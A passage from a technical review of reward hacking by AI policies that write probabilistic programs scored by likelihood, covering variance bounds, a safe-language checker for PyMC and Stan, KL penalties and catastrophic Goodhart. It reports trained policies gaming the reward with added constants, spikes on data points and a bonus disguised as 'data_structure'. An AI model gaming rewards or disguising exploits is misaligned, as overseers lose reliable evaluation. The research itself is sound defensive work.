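| Width of the spike | Width of the broad curve | Log-likelihood with the ratio bound | Log-likelihood if the broad curve stays at 1 |
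|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −8.8 | −8.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | −312 | −6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | −31,733 | −4.3 |

The spike still adds about ln(1/*s*) to the log-likelihood at its own observation. But an observation at distance *D* from the broad curve's centre now subtracts about *c*²*D*²/(2*s*²), which grows much faster as *s* shrinks. A single bell curve is safe for the same reason.

Tan, Chen and Zhang, in *Consistency of the Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Finite Normal Mixture Models*, restate Hathaway's theorem that a best fit exists for any allowed *c* if the sample has more distinct values than the mixture has curves. Without that condition, each distinct value could have its own curve, and all the curves could narrow together while the ratio of their widths stayed at 1. Statisticians usually fix the number of curves in advance, but a policy that writes its own program chooses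 the number itself, so someone would have to limit it too.

For data with several measurements per observation, Coretto and Hennig study a version in which the largest squared width, along any axis of any cluster, may be at most γ times the smallest. This prevents clusters from flattening into ridges or shrinking to points. With γ = 100, widths can differ by up to a factor of ten, and with γ = 1, all clusters must be round and equally wide. Rescaling only one measurement changes which fits the rule allows, unless the analyst first standardises the data.

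### When the true model breaks the rule

If one group of measurements has a thousandth of the spread of another, a bound of *c* = 0.01 excludes the true model, and more data can't bring the estimate to it. *Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Skew Normal Mixtures* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2016) attributes this objection to Chen and colleagues. Both teams prefer penalties, which leave every model available.

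Coretto and Hennig prove that the constrained estimate still converges when the allowed models exclude the true distribution, even if the data don't come from a mixture of the assumed kind. Its limit is the allowed model with the highest expected log-likelihood. They also show that if the data fall into sufficiently well-separated groups, the fitted clusters correspond to those groups.

Another answer is to loosen the bound as data accumulate, so that it eventually admits any true model. Hathaway asked whether this was possible and how fast *c* could shrink. Tan, Chen and Zhang proved that the estimate remains consistent with

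*c* = exp(−*k*(ln *n*)²)

for any positive *k*, where *n* is the number of observations. Tanaka proved the same for *c* = exp(−*n*ᵈ) with *d* between 0 and 1, which eventually becomes even smaller. Earlier work by Tanaka and Takemura had shown that a floor on the spreads themselves can shrink at that rate.

These tiny bounds are enough for the same reason that Tanaka's weak penalty is. A spike of width exp(−*n*ᵈ) adds only about *n*ᵈ nats to the log-likelihood, and a bad fit eventually loses more than that. Tanaka notes that consistency fails if the bound shrinks faster than e⁻ⁿ, since one spike can then add more than *n* nats.

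These guarantees apply to large samples and offer little assurance for a sample of 100. With *k* = 2 and *n* = 100, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Adding a spike as narrow as the bound allows, with a weight of one hundredth, raises the score of the broad curve by about 37 nats. To match that, a two-curve fit without such a spike would have to beat a single curve by 0.37 nats per observation. For two equal groups with centres three standard deviations apart, the gain is only about 0.06 nats per observation.

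Biernacki and Castellan (2011), in *A Data-Driven Bound on Variances for Avoiding Degeneracy in Univariate Gaussian Mixtures*, instead use the data to set a lower bound on the variances. They assume that each curve produced more observations than there are dimensions, which means at least two when each observation is a single number. The bound they derive from this assumption doesn't rely on a large sample, and they prove that the resulting estimates are consistent.

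A rough calculation shows why such a weak assumption helps. The closest two of our five observations are 0.6 apart. A curve with a standard deviation of 0.22 produces two observations at least that far apart about 5% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 practically never does. So a curve that produced two of these observations probably has a standard deviation above 0.2, well above the 0.025 at which the spike starts to score higher.

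A constraint is much less useful when the likelihood keeps rising up to the edge of the allowed region. Jin and colleagues give the example of skewed bell curves, whose lopsidedness depends on a parameter λ. If all the observations lie on one side of a curve's location, the likelihood keeps rising as λ grows, so capping λ at *C* gives an estimate of *C*. The same happens in logistic regression with separated data, where capping the slope at 20 gives an estimate of 20.

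### Three rules for programs

A program can also raise its score in ways that have nothing to do with spreads, such as adding a constant. Karwowski and colleagues therefore define a small language in which such programs can't be written. It differs from an ordinary probabilistic language in three rules:

1. *A program scores each data point exactly once.* It can't use the value before scoring it, but can use it freely afterwards. This blocks programs that score the coin flips twice, never score them, or compute the probability of heads from them.
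2. *A program can't add its own terms to the score.* This blocks constant bonuses and the terms labelled "regularisation".
3. *Every distribution must have a total of 1.* A program can average two densities with weights that add up to 1, but it can't simply add them. Adding a bell curve to itself would give a total of 2.

The ban on using a value before scoring it also covers branching on that value. Suppose a program scores *y* under a bell curve centred on 1 if *y* is positive, and under one centred on −1 otherwise, both with a standard deviation of 1. Each half of the line contributes an area of 0.84, so the total mass is 1.68, even though the program scores *y* only once and each curve is proper. The safe language allows a program to choose between the two curves by tossing a coin, because that choice doesn't depend on *y*.

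### Why the total mass is 1

Consider a program with two observations. It draws an unknown θ from a prior π(θ), scores *y*₁ under a density *f*(*y*₁ | θ), and then scores *y*₂ under a density *g*(*y*₂ | θ, *y*₁). The second density may depend on *y*₁ because the program has already scored it. The reported likelihood is

*Z*(*y*₁, *y*₂) = ∫ π(θ) *f*(*y*₁ | θ) *g*(*y*₂ | θ, *y*₁) dθ

To get the total mass, integrate *Z* over both observations. Nothing in the integral is negative, so we can integrate in any order, and it helps to start with the observation scored last:

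- Only *g* contains *y*₂. Since *g* is a proper density for every θ and *y*₁, its integral over *y*₂ is 1, which leaves π(θ) *f*(*y*₁ | θ).
- Only *f* now contains *y*₁, and its integral over *y*₁ is 1, which leaves π(θ).
- The prior is proper, so its integral over θ is 1.

The total mass is therefore 1. Each exploit described earlier breaks a step of this proof. Scoring *y*₂ twice invalidates the first integral, centring *f* on *y*₁ itself the second, and an improper prior the third. A constant bonus multiplies the total mass by a constant.

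Karwowski and colleagues extend this to all programs in the language by induction on how a program is built. A program that only returns a value or draws a random one uses no data and has mass 1. One that scores a single data point has mass 1 because the density is proper. If one program runs after another, integrating over the later program's data gives 1 whatever the earlier one passed on, and integrating over the earlier one's data then gives 1 as well. When a program branches, both branches must score the same data, so each integrates to 1 over that data. The branch probabilities add up to 1, so the whole program also has mass 1.

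The theorem doesn't depend on the policy's information or objective, so it holds even if the policy has had access to the test data. However, it applies to an idealised language with exact real numbers and no recursion. It doesn't cover numerical overflow or errors in estimating the likelihood by simulation.

### Checkers for PyMC and Stan

Karwowski and colleagues built approximate versions of these rules for two real languages. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before its likelihood is computed. It rejects models that contain `Potential` terms, use unconstrained custom densities, or don't tie their observations to the supplied data. SafeStan, which checks a Stan program's code, is stricter. It requires each data variable to appear in exactly one scoring statement, with a built-in distribution, and each parameter to have exactly one prior.

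| Check | Programs checked | Rejected or penalised | Wrong total mass in a separate audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePyMC, selected exploits | 20 | 20 | – |
| SafePyMC, honest example | 1 | 0 | – |
| SafeStan during training | 4,550 | 8 | 0 of 218 |
| GPT-5.2 as judge during training | 9,203 | 3 | 0 of 420 |
| No check during training | – | – | 11 of 961 |

The 20 exploits came from the highest-scoring programs, which relied mainly on `Potential` terms, so banning that construct was enough to reject them all. SafePyMC also rejected all 116 programs with a positive reward across all the training runs. A single example without an exploit is too little to estimate how often SafePyMC rejects good models.

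SafePyMC also has gaps. Karwowski and colleagues say the checker can't be made complete, because Python lets a program change a model's internals while it runs. Its three tests also seem to miss the program that computed the probability of heads from the flips, since that program scores the supplied flips once and adds no bonus. SafeStan's rules directly forbid computing the probability from the flips.

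Over 12 training steps in the SafeStan run, the researchers translated each PyMC program into Stan and ran a lightweight form of the checker on it, without the full compiler check. Of the eight penalized programs, five had only mentioned `Potential` in a comment. The other three broke the rules by adding score terms, branching on unscored data, or both.

In the judge's run, one penalised program had added log(1 + exp(−*dn*)) under the name "data_structure". The judge detected this term from the program's structure. Nobody labelled all 9,203 programs independently, so the judge's miss rate is unknown.

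The audits found no programs with the wrong total mass in either run, but this is weak evidence that the checks reduced hacking. At the unchecked rate of 1.1%, a sample of 218 would contain about 2.5 such programs on average, and would contain none about 8% of the time. But the combined sample of 638 would contain about seven, so chance alone is unlikely to explain finding none.

But the checks may not be the explanation either. About 4% of valid programs in the main unchecked runs contained a `Potential` term. At that rate, about 180 programs in the SafeStan run would have contained one, but the checker found only a handful. Eight penalties in 12 steps could hardly have caused such a large difference, so the runs probably differed in other ways. A convincing test would run the same training with and without the check, for long enough that exploits become common in the unchecked run.

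### How many ordinary models fit the rules

A restricted language can exclude the true model, just as a bound on spreads can. To see how much SafeStan excludes, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from tutorials, talks, a textbook and public databases. A language model tried to translate each into SafeStan:

| Result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already compatible | 315 | 27% |
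| Compatible after a mechanical rewrite | 406 | 35% |
| Needs a larger change | 442 | 38% |

So 62% were compatible. The share ranged from 49% in posteriordb, a collection for testing inference software, to 88% in case studies by the statistician Michael Betancourt. The researchers ran the original and translated versions of the compatible models to confirm that the results matched. They did not check the other 442 this way, so the language model may have missed some easy rewrites.

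Improper priors were the most common obstacle, affecting 164 models. Another 40 contained a hand-written mixture, which in Stan requires a free score term. Karwowski and colleagues project that proper priors and a built-in mixture operation would make these 204 models compatible, bringing the total to 925, or 79.5%. Most of the remaining obstacles were more specialised, such as hidden states or censored observations, for which Stan has no built-in distribution.

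Karwowski and colleagues suggest using very wide proper priors, but widening a prior lowers the marginal likelihood, which is the reward here. Mechanically translating models to use proper priors would therefore put them at a disadvantage that depends on an arbitrary choice of width.

### What each restriction misses

The safe language allows narrow spikes. Hathaway's bound rules out a narrow spike beside a broad curve but doesn't restrict the total mass. The table shows how both restrictions apply to programs for the same five observations, with *c* = 0.01.

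| Program | Log-likelihood | Total mass | Narrowest width ÷ widest | Safe language | Ratio bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest bell curve | −7.5 | 1 | 1 | Allows | Allows |
| Broad curve plus a spike of width 10⁻¹⁰ at 0.5 | 11.8 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Allows | Rejects |
| Two broad curves plus a bonus of 20 nats | 12.5 | 485 million | 1 | Rejects | Allows |
| Five spikes of width 0.001, one on each observation | 21.9 | 1 | 1 | Allows | Allows |

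The safe language treats the 0.5 in the second program as an ordinary constant, and no rule can distinguish a number the policy chose for a good reason from one it copied from the data. The program with the bonus passes the ratio bound because its curves are equally wide.

The five equal spikes pass both restrictions and score highest. The ratio bound doesn't rule them out because there are as many curves as observations, which violates the condition in Hathaway's theorem. The policy can also raise the total to 29.9 nats without a mixture, by writing a program that scores each observation under its own bell curve of width 0.001, centred on the known value. The total rises because the curves no longer split the weight between them.

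Adding a minimum standard deviation to the safe language would be easy. Its formal definition already replaces a zero or negative standard deviation with 1, so that every bell curve is proper. The definition could also raise any standard deviation below some minimum σ_min to σ_min. The curve's area would still be 1, so the theorem would still hold, and no bell curve could be higher than 0.399/σ_min. As with a penalty on spreads, every other kind of distribution would need its own limit.

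A floor that works for a two-curve mixture can still be far too low for a program with many curves. Five curves of width 0.5, one centered on each observation, score about −7.2, slightly above the honest curve's −7.5. The floor would have to be about 0.7 for the honest curve to score as well, which is high given that the standard deviation of the whole sample is only 1.08. A floor that high would also rule out most honest models with narrow clusters.

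## Priors and the KL penalty

A prior can make very narrow curves and very steep slopes improbable. Some statisticians then report the highest point of the posterior, while others average over the whole posterior. The choice matters because a spike can be infinitely high and still contain very little probability. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is closely related to averaging over the posterior.

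### The peak of the posterior

The log posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log prior, up to a constant. Maximising it is therefore the same as maximising a penalised likelihood, with the negative log prior as the penalty.

The standard prior for mixtures comes from Fraley and Raftery (2007), in *Bayesian Regularization for Normal Mixture Estimation and Model-Based Clustering*. *An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education* (2023) explains that they use a uniform prior on the weights, a normal prior on each centre given its curve's variance, and an inverse-gamma prior on each variance. By default, the scale of the inverse-gamma prior is the variance of the whole sample divided by the square of the number of curves, and the prior on each centre has the same weight as a hundredth of an observation.

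In the earlier example with five observations and two curves, the penalty on a curve of width *s* contains the term 0.18/*s*², which outweighs any logarithmic gain from narrowing the curve. If a curve fits only the observation 0.5, the next round of EM gives it a standard deviation of about 0.23 instead of 0.

Fraley and Raftery found that their method avoids degenerate fits and gives results similar to ordinary maximum likelihood when the likelihood causes no such fits. They also modified BIC, the usual criterion for choosing the number of curves. BIC subtracts a penalty for each parameter from the maximised log-likelihood, which makes no sense when the maximum is infinite, so their version uses the log-likelihood at the posterior's peak instead. *CliPS* (2026) still lists the prior's smoothing of the likelihood among the advantages of Bayesian clustering.

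### A default prior for separated data

*A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) proposes a prior meant for software to apply without knowing anything about the subject. The method rescales each numerical predictor to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It then gives each coefficient a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with very long tails, centred on 0 with a scale of 2.5. The constant term gets a scale of 10.

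The reasoning is that few real predictors change the log-odds by more than 5, which is enough to move a probability from about 0.01 to 0.5. The prior's long tails still allow an occasional large coefficient. In the simplest case, the prior is a longer-tailed version of Firth's correction, which adds half a success and half a failure.

Their main example uses American election surveys from 1952 to 2000. In 1964, none of the black respondents supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, so the maximum likelihood coefficient for race was minus infinity. The Cauchy prior gave a reasonable coefficient for 1964 and barely changed those for other years. In a model for filling in missing data about homeless people with HIV, the prior changed one coefficient from −20.99 (standard error 889) to −6.74 (standard error 1.2).

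The prior can also change an estimate a lot when the maximum likelihood estimate is finite. In an experiment that gave four doses of a toxin to 20 animals, it cut the coefficient for dose from 10.2 to 5.4. Gelman and colleagues defend this by arguing that an effect as large as 10.2 is implausible and the data are weak. They also tested predictions on 45 datasets, and Cauchy-type priors did better than existing implementations of normal and Laplace priors.

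For the four separated points in the earlier logistic regression, the posterior peaks at a slope of about 0.7, half the slope from Firth's correction. Both estimates are finite, but with so little data the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If every pair of answers in a preference dataset had its own score gap with this Cauchy prior, a single judgement would give an estimated gap of about 1.0.

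### Infinite height, little probability

A prior can make the spike harmless without removing it. Suppose we have the same five observations and the mixture of two equally weighted curves, one of them fixed with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. We give the other curve's centre a uniform prior from −3 to 3 and its width a uniform prior from 0 to 1. This prior doesn't penalize narrow curves, so the posterior density still goes to infinity as the second curve narrows onto any of the observations, and anyone who reports the posterior's peak will still report a spike.

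But the posterior probability of a width below 0.01 is only about 0.5%, less than the 1% it had under the prior. The posterior density is enormous near a data point, but only in a tiny region, because a curve of width 0.01 raises the likelihood only if its centre lands within about 0.01 of an observation. Someone who draws models from this posterior, or averages over it, will rarely encounter a spike.

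### Training as a Bayesian update

Let π_ref be the reference policy, *r* the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise

average reward under π − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The earlier discussion of DPO used the solution to this problem. To derive it, define

π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β log(*Z* π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)). If we substitute this into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

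β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is highest, at zero, when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same short proof and traces the result to earlier work that treats control as inference.

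If the reward is a log-likelihood, exp(*r*/β) is the likelihood raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the best policy is the Bayesian posterior over the models that the policy can write. At β = 0.1, the likelihood is raised to the tenth power, as if every observation had occurred ten times.

Suppose the reference policy proposes a coin's heads probability *p* uniformly between 0 and 1, and the data are two heads. The trained policy's proposals average 0.75 at β = 1 and 0.95 at β = 0.1. Without a penalty, the best policy always proposes 1.

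Korbak and colleagues point out that training without the penalty makes the model collapse onto the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. The penalty therefore keeps outputs varied and also guards against a bad reward. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing β.

The practical benefit may also be modest. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. They yield more proxy reward at that divergence, but no more true reward.

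### When the best policy exists

The derivation assumes that *Z* is finite, but a spike can make it infinite. Suppose the policy outputs a mixture of a broad curve and a curve of width *s* centred exactly on a known data point. The likelihood grows like 1/*s* as *s* shrinks, so exp(*r*/β) grows like *s*^(−1/β).

Now suppose the reference policy's density over widths behaves like *s*^(*k* − 1) near zero. Its probability of writing a width below *s* then falls like *s*^*k*. The part of *Z* near the spike is the integral of

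*s*^(*k* − 1 − 1/β)

down to *s* = 0, which is finite only if *k* is greater than 1/β. Otherwise there is no best policy, because the policy can always raise the objective by writing narrower curves, even after paying the KL penalty.

The condition is weaker if the reference policy spreads its centres over a continuous range. A curve of width *s* then reaches the data point only if its centre falls within roughly *s* of that point, and the probability of this is proportional to *s*. This adds one power of *s* to the integral, so *k* only has to be greater than 1/β − 1.

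| Reference policy's centres | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on the data point | *k* > 1 | *k* > 10 |
| Spread over a range | *k* > 0 | *k* > 9 |

An even spread of widths has *k* = 1. At β = 1, this is enough if the centres are spread over a range, which is why the spike held so little probability in the five-point example. It isn't enough if the centre is fixed on the data point. At β = 0.1, it isn't enough in either case. With *k* = 10, curves narrower than a given width become 1,024 times rarer each time that width is halved.

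Repeated observations tighten the condition, as a small β does. If a value occurs *m* times, *m*/β replaces 1/β. Two equal observations are therefore enough for a uniform prior on the widths to make *Z* infinite at β = 1, even if the centres are spread over a range. The inverse-gamma prior that Fraley and Raftery use keeps *Z* finite in all of these cases, because it falls faster than any power of *s* as *s* approaches zero.

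A language model is a much worse prior for widths. It can write "1e-300" in about as many tokens as "0.001", so extremely small widths need not be very improbable. Floating-point arithmetic keeps *Z* finite by limiting how small a width can get, but the best policy may still be useless.

Suppose that one in a billion of the reference policy's programs combines a broad curve with a spike of width 10⁻³⁰⁰ on the observation 0.5, and that the rest use the honest single curve. The spike program scores about 687 nats more. At β = 1, the best policy writes almost only spike programs. It writes mostly honest programs only if β is above about 33, and at β = 50 about one program in a thousand still has the spike. A penalty that strong also suppresses the useful part of the reward. If one honest model fits 10 nats better than another, its odds against the other are only 1.2 times what they were under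 the reference policy.

The prompt determines which row of the table applies. In the training loop that Karwowski and colleagues describe, the model that writes programs is given the training data. Its reference policy could therefore copy a data point exactly, so the stricter condition is needed. The reference policy also isn't a prior in the usual sense, because it already depends on the data used to compute the likelihood.

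### Heavy-tailed errors

The same weakness appears with rewards that are not likelihoods. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as the true utility plus an error, and consider errors with a heavy tail, whose probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

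The proof moves a small amount of probability to outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose the probability that a reward exceeds *x* is 1/*x*³ for every *x* above 1, so that the average reward is 1.5:

| Change to the policy | Average reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1% of outputs have rewards above 1,000 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.001% of outputs have rewards above 1,000,000 | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

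As the rewarded outputs become rarer and more extreme, achieving the same average reward takes less and less KL divergence. With an exponential distribution of the same mean, raising the average to 16.5 would take at least 7.6 nats.

If the enormous rewards come from errors and the true utility has a light tail, utility barely changes on average, because nearly all outputs are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For language models, the proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require the error to be independent of utility.

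They also prove a more hopeful result. If utility and error are independent, both have light tails and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's true utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. But a light tail doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. The Gaussian spike has a light tail by their definition, because its reward exceeds *x* only if the width is below about e^(−*x*), and the probability of that falls exponentially, in proportion to e^(−*kx*). Yet there is no best policy once β falls to 1/*k*, and with a heavy tail there is none at any β. The result therefore makes sense only for tails that fall faster than every exponential, such as the normal distribution's.

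### Evidence from reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

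Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and Llama assigned it a log-probability of about −1,340 nats. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, despite a large KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama.

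This is reasonable evidence that these two models don't have the problem, at least for the outputs the search could reach. It doesn't cover likelihood rewards for programs, where the five-point spike takes only a short piece of text and gains hundreds of nats.

Light tails also don't rule out reward hacking when the error depends on true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. Those errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 8 then requires either a true quality of 8, which is almost impossible, or a middling answer with an error of at least 7, which is rare but far more likely. Selecting for very high scores therefore yields middling answers, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.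 Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why quality declined under strong optimisation in earlier experiments.

They also doubt that training would usually end up at the low-divergence policies in their proof. A training run may instead increase both the reward and the divergence, possibly with some real improvement. A bounded reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can distort the goal if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

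### Replies and alternatives

A reader of the forum version, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, asked why errors should have heavier tails than utility. According to the reply, some cases of reward hacking have produced very high rewards, but errors might stay small if the reward model is as capable as the policy and keeps receiving new data. So the theorem shows what a KL penalty can't guarantee, but how often this matters is still an empirical question.

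The forum version also suggests replacing the KL divergence with another measure. A later note in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a 2025 result by Laidlaw and colleagues for the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared ratio of the two policies' probabilities over the reference policy's outputs, minus 1. If the proxy reward is sufficiently correlated with the true reward, limiting this divergence also limits the gap between the two rewards.

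The example with rewards above 1,000 shows why squaring helps. There, the outputs have a reference probability of one in a billion, and the policy makes them ten million times as likely. The KL divergence uses only the logarithm of that ratio and comes to 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence, which squares it, is about 100,000. For rewards above 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 and the chi-squared divergence rises to 100 million.

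Another option is to keep the KL penalty but use the rescaled rewards of Khalaf and colleagues, which depend only on rank and are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the best policy for such a reward makes the highest-scoring outputs only about ten times as likely as before. The one-in-a-billion spike would then appear in about one program in a hundred million. The drawback is that the same limit applies to the best honest programs, however much better they fit.

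Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that keeping the whole distribution close to the reference is too conservative, because it penalises unusual answers whether they are good or bad. They instead subtract a penalty from each answer's reward. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and base the penalty for a new answer on the network's prediction error.

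They tested this with best-of-*n* sampling, using up to 512 answers per question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selection by the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% with all 512 answers. Adding the penalty raised the peak to 82.6% and the result with all 512 answers to 81.1%. On two other sets of problems, the penalty alone did better than the penalty and reward model together, so the reward model seems to have added little there. The experiments only selected among the reference policy's answers, so they don't show how well the penalty would work if a policy were trained against it.

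### Who writes the prior

A policy that writes a whole program also writes the program's prior, so it can bring back the spike (see the discussion of Gaussian mixtures). How much it gains depends on which priors it controls.

Suppose the data consist of one measurement, 0.5, which the model treats as a centre plus noise. The evaluator could set the standard deviation of the noise to 1 and give the centre a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

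| What the policy chooses | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.2 |
| The prior on the centre | At most −0.9 |
| The prior on the centre and the noise level, both with a standard deviation of 0.001 | 5.6 |

In the second row, the policy puts the whole prior on 0.5 and gains 2.3 nats, the most possible with a fixed noise level. In the third row, the spike returns, and each further tenfold cut in both standard deviations adds another 2.3 nats. The safe language of Karwowski and colleagues allows all of these programs, as it does other spikes.

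Banning priors that depend on the data would also exclude good statistical practice. Fraley and Raftery take the scale of their prior from the sample variance, and Gelman and colleagues rescale predictors by their standard deviations. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the prior depend on the data and see no harm in it. These statisticians fixed a rule in advance and used only broad features of the sample, whereas rewarding a policy with the marginal likelihood favors priors that use the exact values.

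A KL penalty on the policy doesn't restore the protection by itself. It penalizes programs that are improbable under the reference policy rather than programs with narrow priors, and a program with "0.5" and "0.001" in its prior may be fairly probable under a language model that has the data in its context.

The evaluator could fix the priors on all the noise levels before the policy sees the data. The policy would then compete on the structure of its models, but it could no longer use what it knows about the noise. For example, if it knew that a factory's steel rods vary by about a millimetre, it couldn't put that in the prior.

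## Changing the score: rounding, unseen data and other rules

Penalties, constraints and priors keep the likelihood as the score and are meant to stop models from exploiting it. Statisticians have also replaced the likelihood with other scores. Some of these remove the infinite densities, and others remove the constants that a program can add to its own likelihood, but none does both for every kind of program.

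### Recorded values are intervals

If a gauge reads 0.5 and shows one decimal place, the true value lies between 0.45 and 0.55. A model's probability for this interval is the area under its density curve there. This area can't exceed 1, so the log score can't exceed 0, however narrow the curve is.

Liu, Wu and Meeker (2015), in *Understanding and Addressing the Unbounded "Likelihood" Problem*, call the interval version the "correct likelihood" and treat the usual density as an approximation to it. The approximation works when the density is nearly constant across the interval, because the area under the curve is close to its height times the interval's width, but it fails when a curve is narrower than the interval.

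Take the earlier mixture for the five observations, with half its weight on a curve of width *s* centred on 0.5, and suppose that all five values are rounded to 0.1:

| Width *s* | Total log density | Total log probability of the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.5 | −19.0 |
| 0.1 | −8.8 | −20.4 |
| 0.01 | −6.6 | −19.5 |
| 0.001 | −4.3 | −19.5 |

Once the spike fits inside its interval, narrowing the spike further doesn't raise the score. The sensible fit in the first row now has the highest score of the four.

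The single bell curve's lead over the half-weight spike is small, though. Lowering the spike's weight to 0.17 gives a score of −18.4, slightly better than the best single curve's −19.0. Rounding also limits the spike less as measurements get finer, because each extra decimal place improves the spike's score relative to the single curve's by another 2.3 nats. With the same values recorded to the nearest 0.01, even the half-weight spike beats the single curve by 1.8 nats. If the evaluator took the interval from the computer's number format, which is accurate to about 10⁻¹⁶ near 0.5, the spike would win by about 34 nats.

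The width of the interval therefore has to reflect the measurement. Liu and colleagues say one can usually infer the rounding from the data, and must otherwise choose a width. According to *Concave likelihood-based regression with finite-support response variables* (2022), much of the older literature instead corrected methods for continuous data to reduce the bias from grouping. The exact interval likelihood can also be easier to maximise, since in some regression models its logarithm is concave, with no misleading local peaks.

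Interval probabilities have two more advantages as rewards. They don't depend on the unit of measurement, so a prediction of a steel rod's length gets the same score in metres and in millimetres. Also, a reward above 0 proves that something is wrong, as it does for coin flips.

They don't stop a policy from copying the data. Five narrow curves with equal weights, one on each observation, score −8.0. A program that gives each observation its own narrow curve scores 0, the maximum.

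### Noise instead of intervals

Computing areas is hard when each observation is an image with thousands of pixels. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes how image modellers dealt with this. Digital images usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many models treat it as continuous. Such a model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood even on test images, because test images use the same 256 values as the training images.

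The remedy is dequantisation, which adds random noise *u*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, to every pixel. For a single pixel with value *x* and a model density *q*,

average of log *q*(*x* + *u*) ≤ log ∫ *q*(*x* + *u*) d*u* = log *Q*(*x*)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. *Q*(*x*) is the model's probability for the whole interval from *x* to *x* + 1, so the average score can't exceed 0. *Flow++* (2019) concludes that training on the noisy data can't make a model collapse onto the whole numbers.

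Suppose a pixel's value is always 100. Without noise, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.001 scores 6.0 nats, and narrower curves score higher. With noise, the values spread evenly between 100 and 101. The best bell curve then has a standard deviation of 0.29 and an average score of −0.18 nats.

That curve gives the interval a log probability of −0.09, so adding noise makes the curve look slightly worse than it is. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) notes that this gap puts continuous models at a disadvantage against models that predict the whole numbers directly. It reduces the gap by training a second model to choose the noise. Adding noise is now standard practice, according to *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025), although in diffusion models it creates a mismatch between the noise used in training and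 the noise used in testing.

The same method would suit probabilistic programs because they already output densities. The evaluator would add noise as wide as the rounding interval, drawing it only after the policy has written its program.

### Leaving observations out

The usual defence against copying is to score a model on data that its author has not seen. This can work well for kernel density estimation, which places a bell curve of width *h*, called the bandwidth, on every observation and averages the curves. If we choose *h* to maximise the likelihood of the same observations, the best value is 0, because every observation has a curve centred on it.

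Broniatowski and colleagues (1989), in *On the relationship between stability of extreme order statistics*, credit a repair to Habbema and colleagues (1974) and Duin (1976). Leave out each observation in turn, compute its density from the remaining curves, and add up the logarithms. For the five observations:

| Bandwidth | All observations included | Each left out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | −8.3 | −9.1 |
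| 0.1 | −1.1 | −141 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 | −14,039 |

The leave-one-out score is highest near a bandwidth of 1.3. Below that, each observation soon lies too far from its neighbours' curves.

This makes the method sensitive to outliers. A sixth observation at 10 would raise the best bandwidth to about 4.2 and blur the other five into one wide hump. Broniatowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the resulting estimate converges to the true density if and only if the largest and smallest observations stabilize in a suitable sense as the sample grows.

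Podgórski and Wallin (2013), in *Maximizing leave-one-out likelihood for the location parameter of unbounded densities*, consider densities that are infinite at their centre and behave like |*x*|^α near it, with α between −1 and 0. Even when the model is true, the likelihood is infinite whenever the proposed centre coincides with an observation. Their estimator maximizes the likelihood after dropping the factor for the observation closest to the proposed centre.

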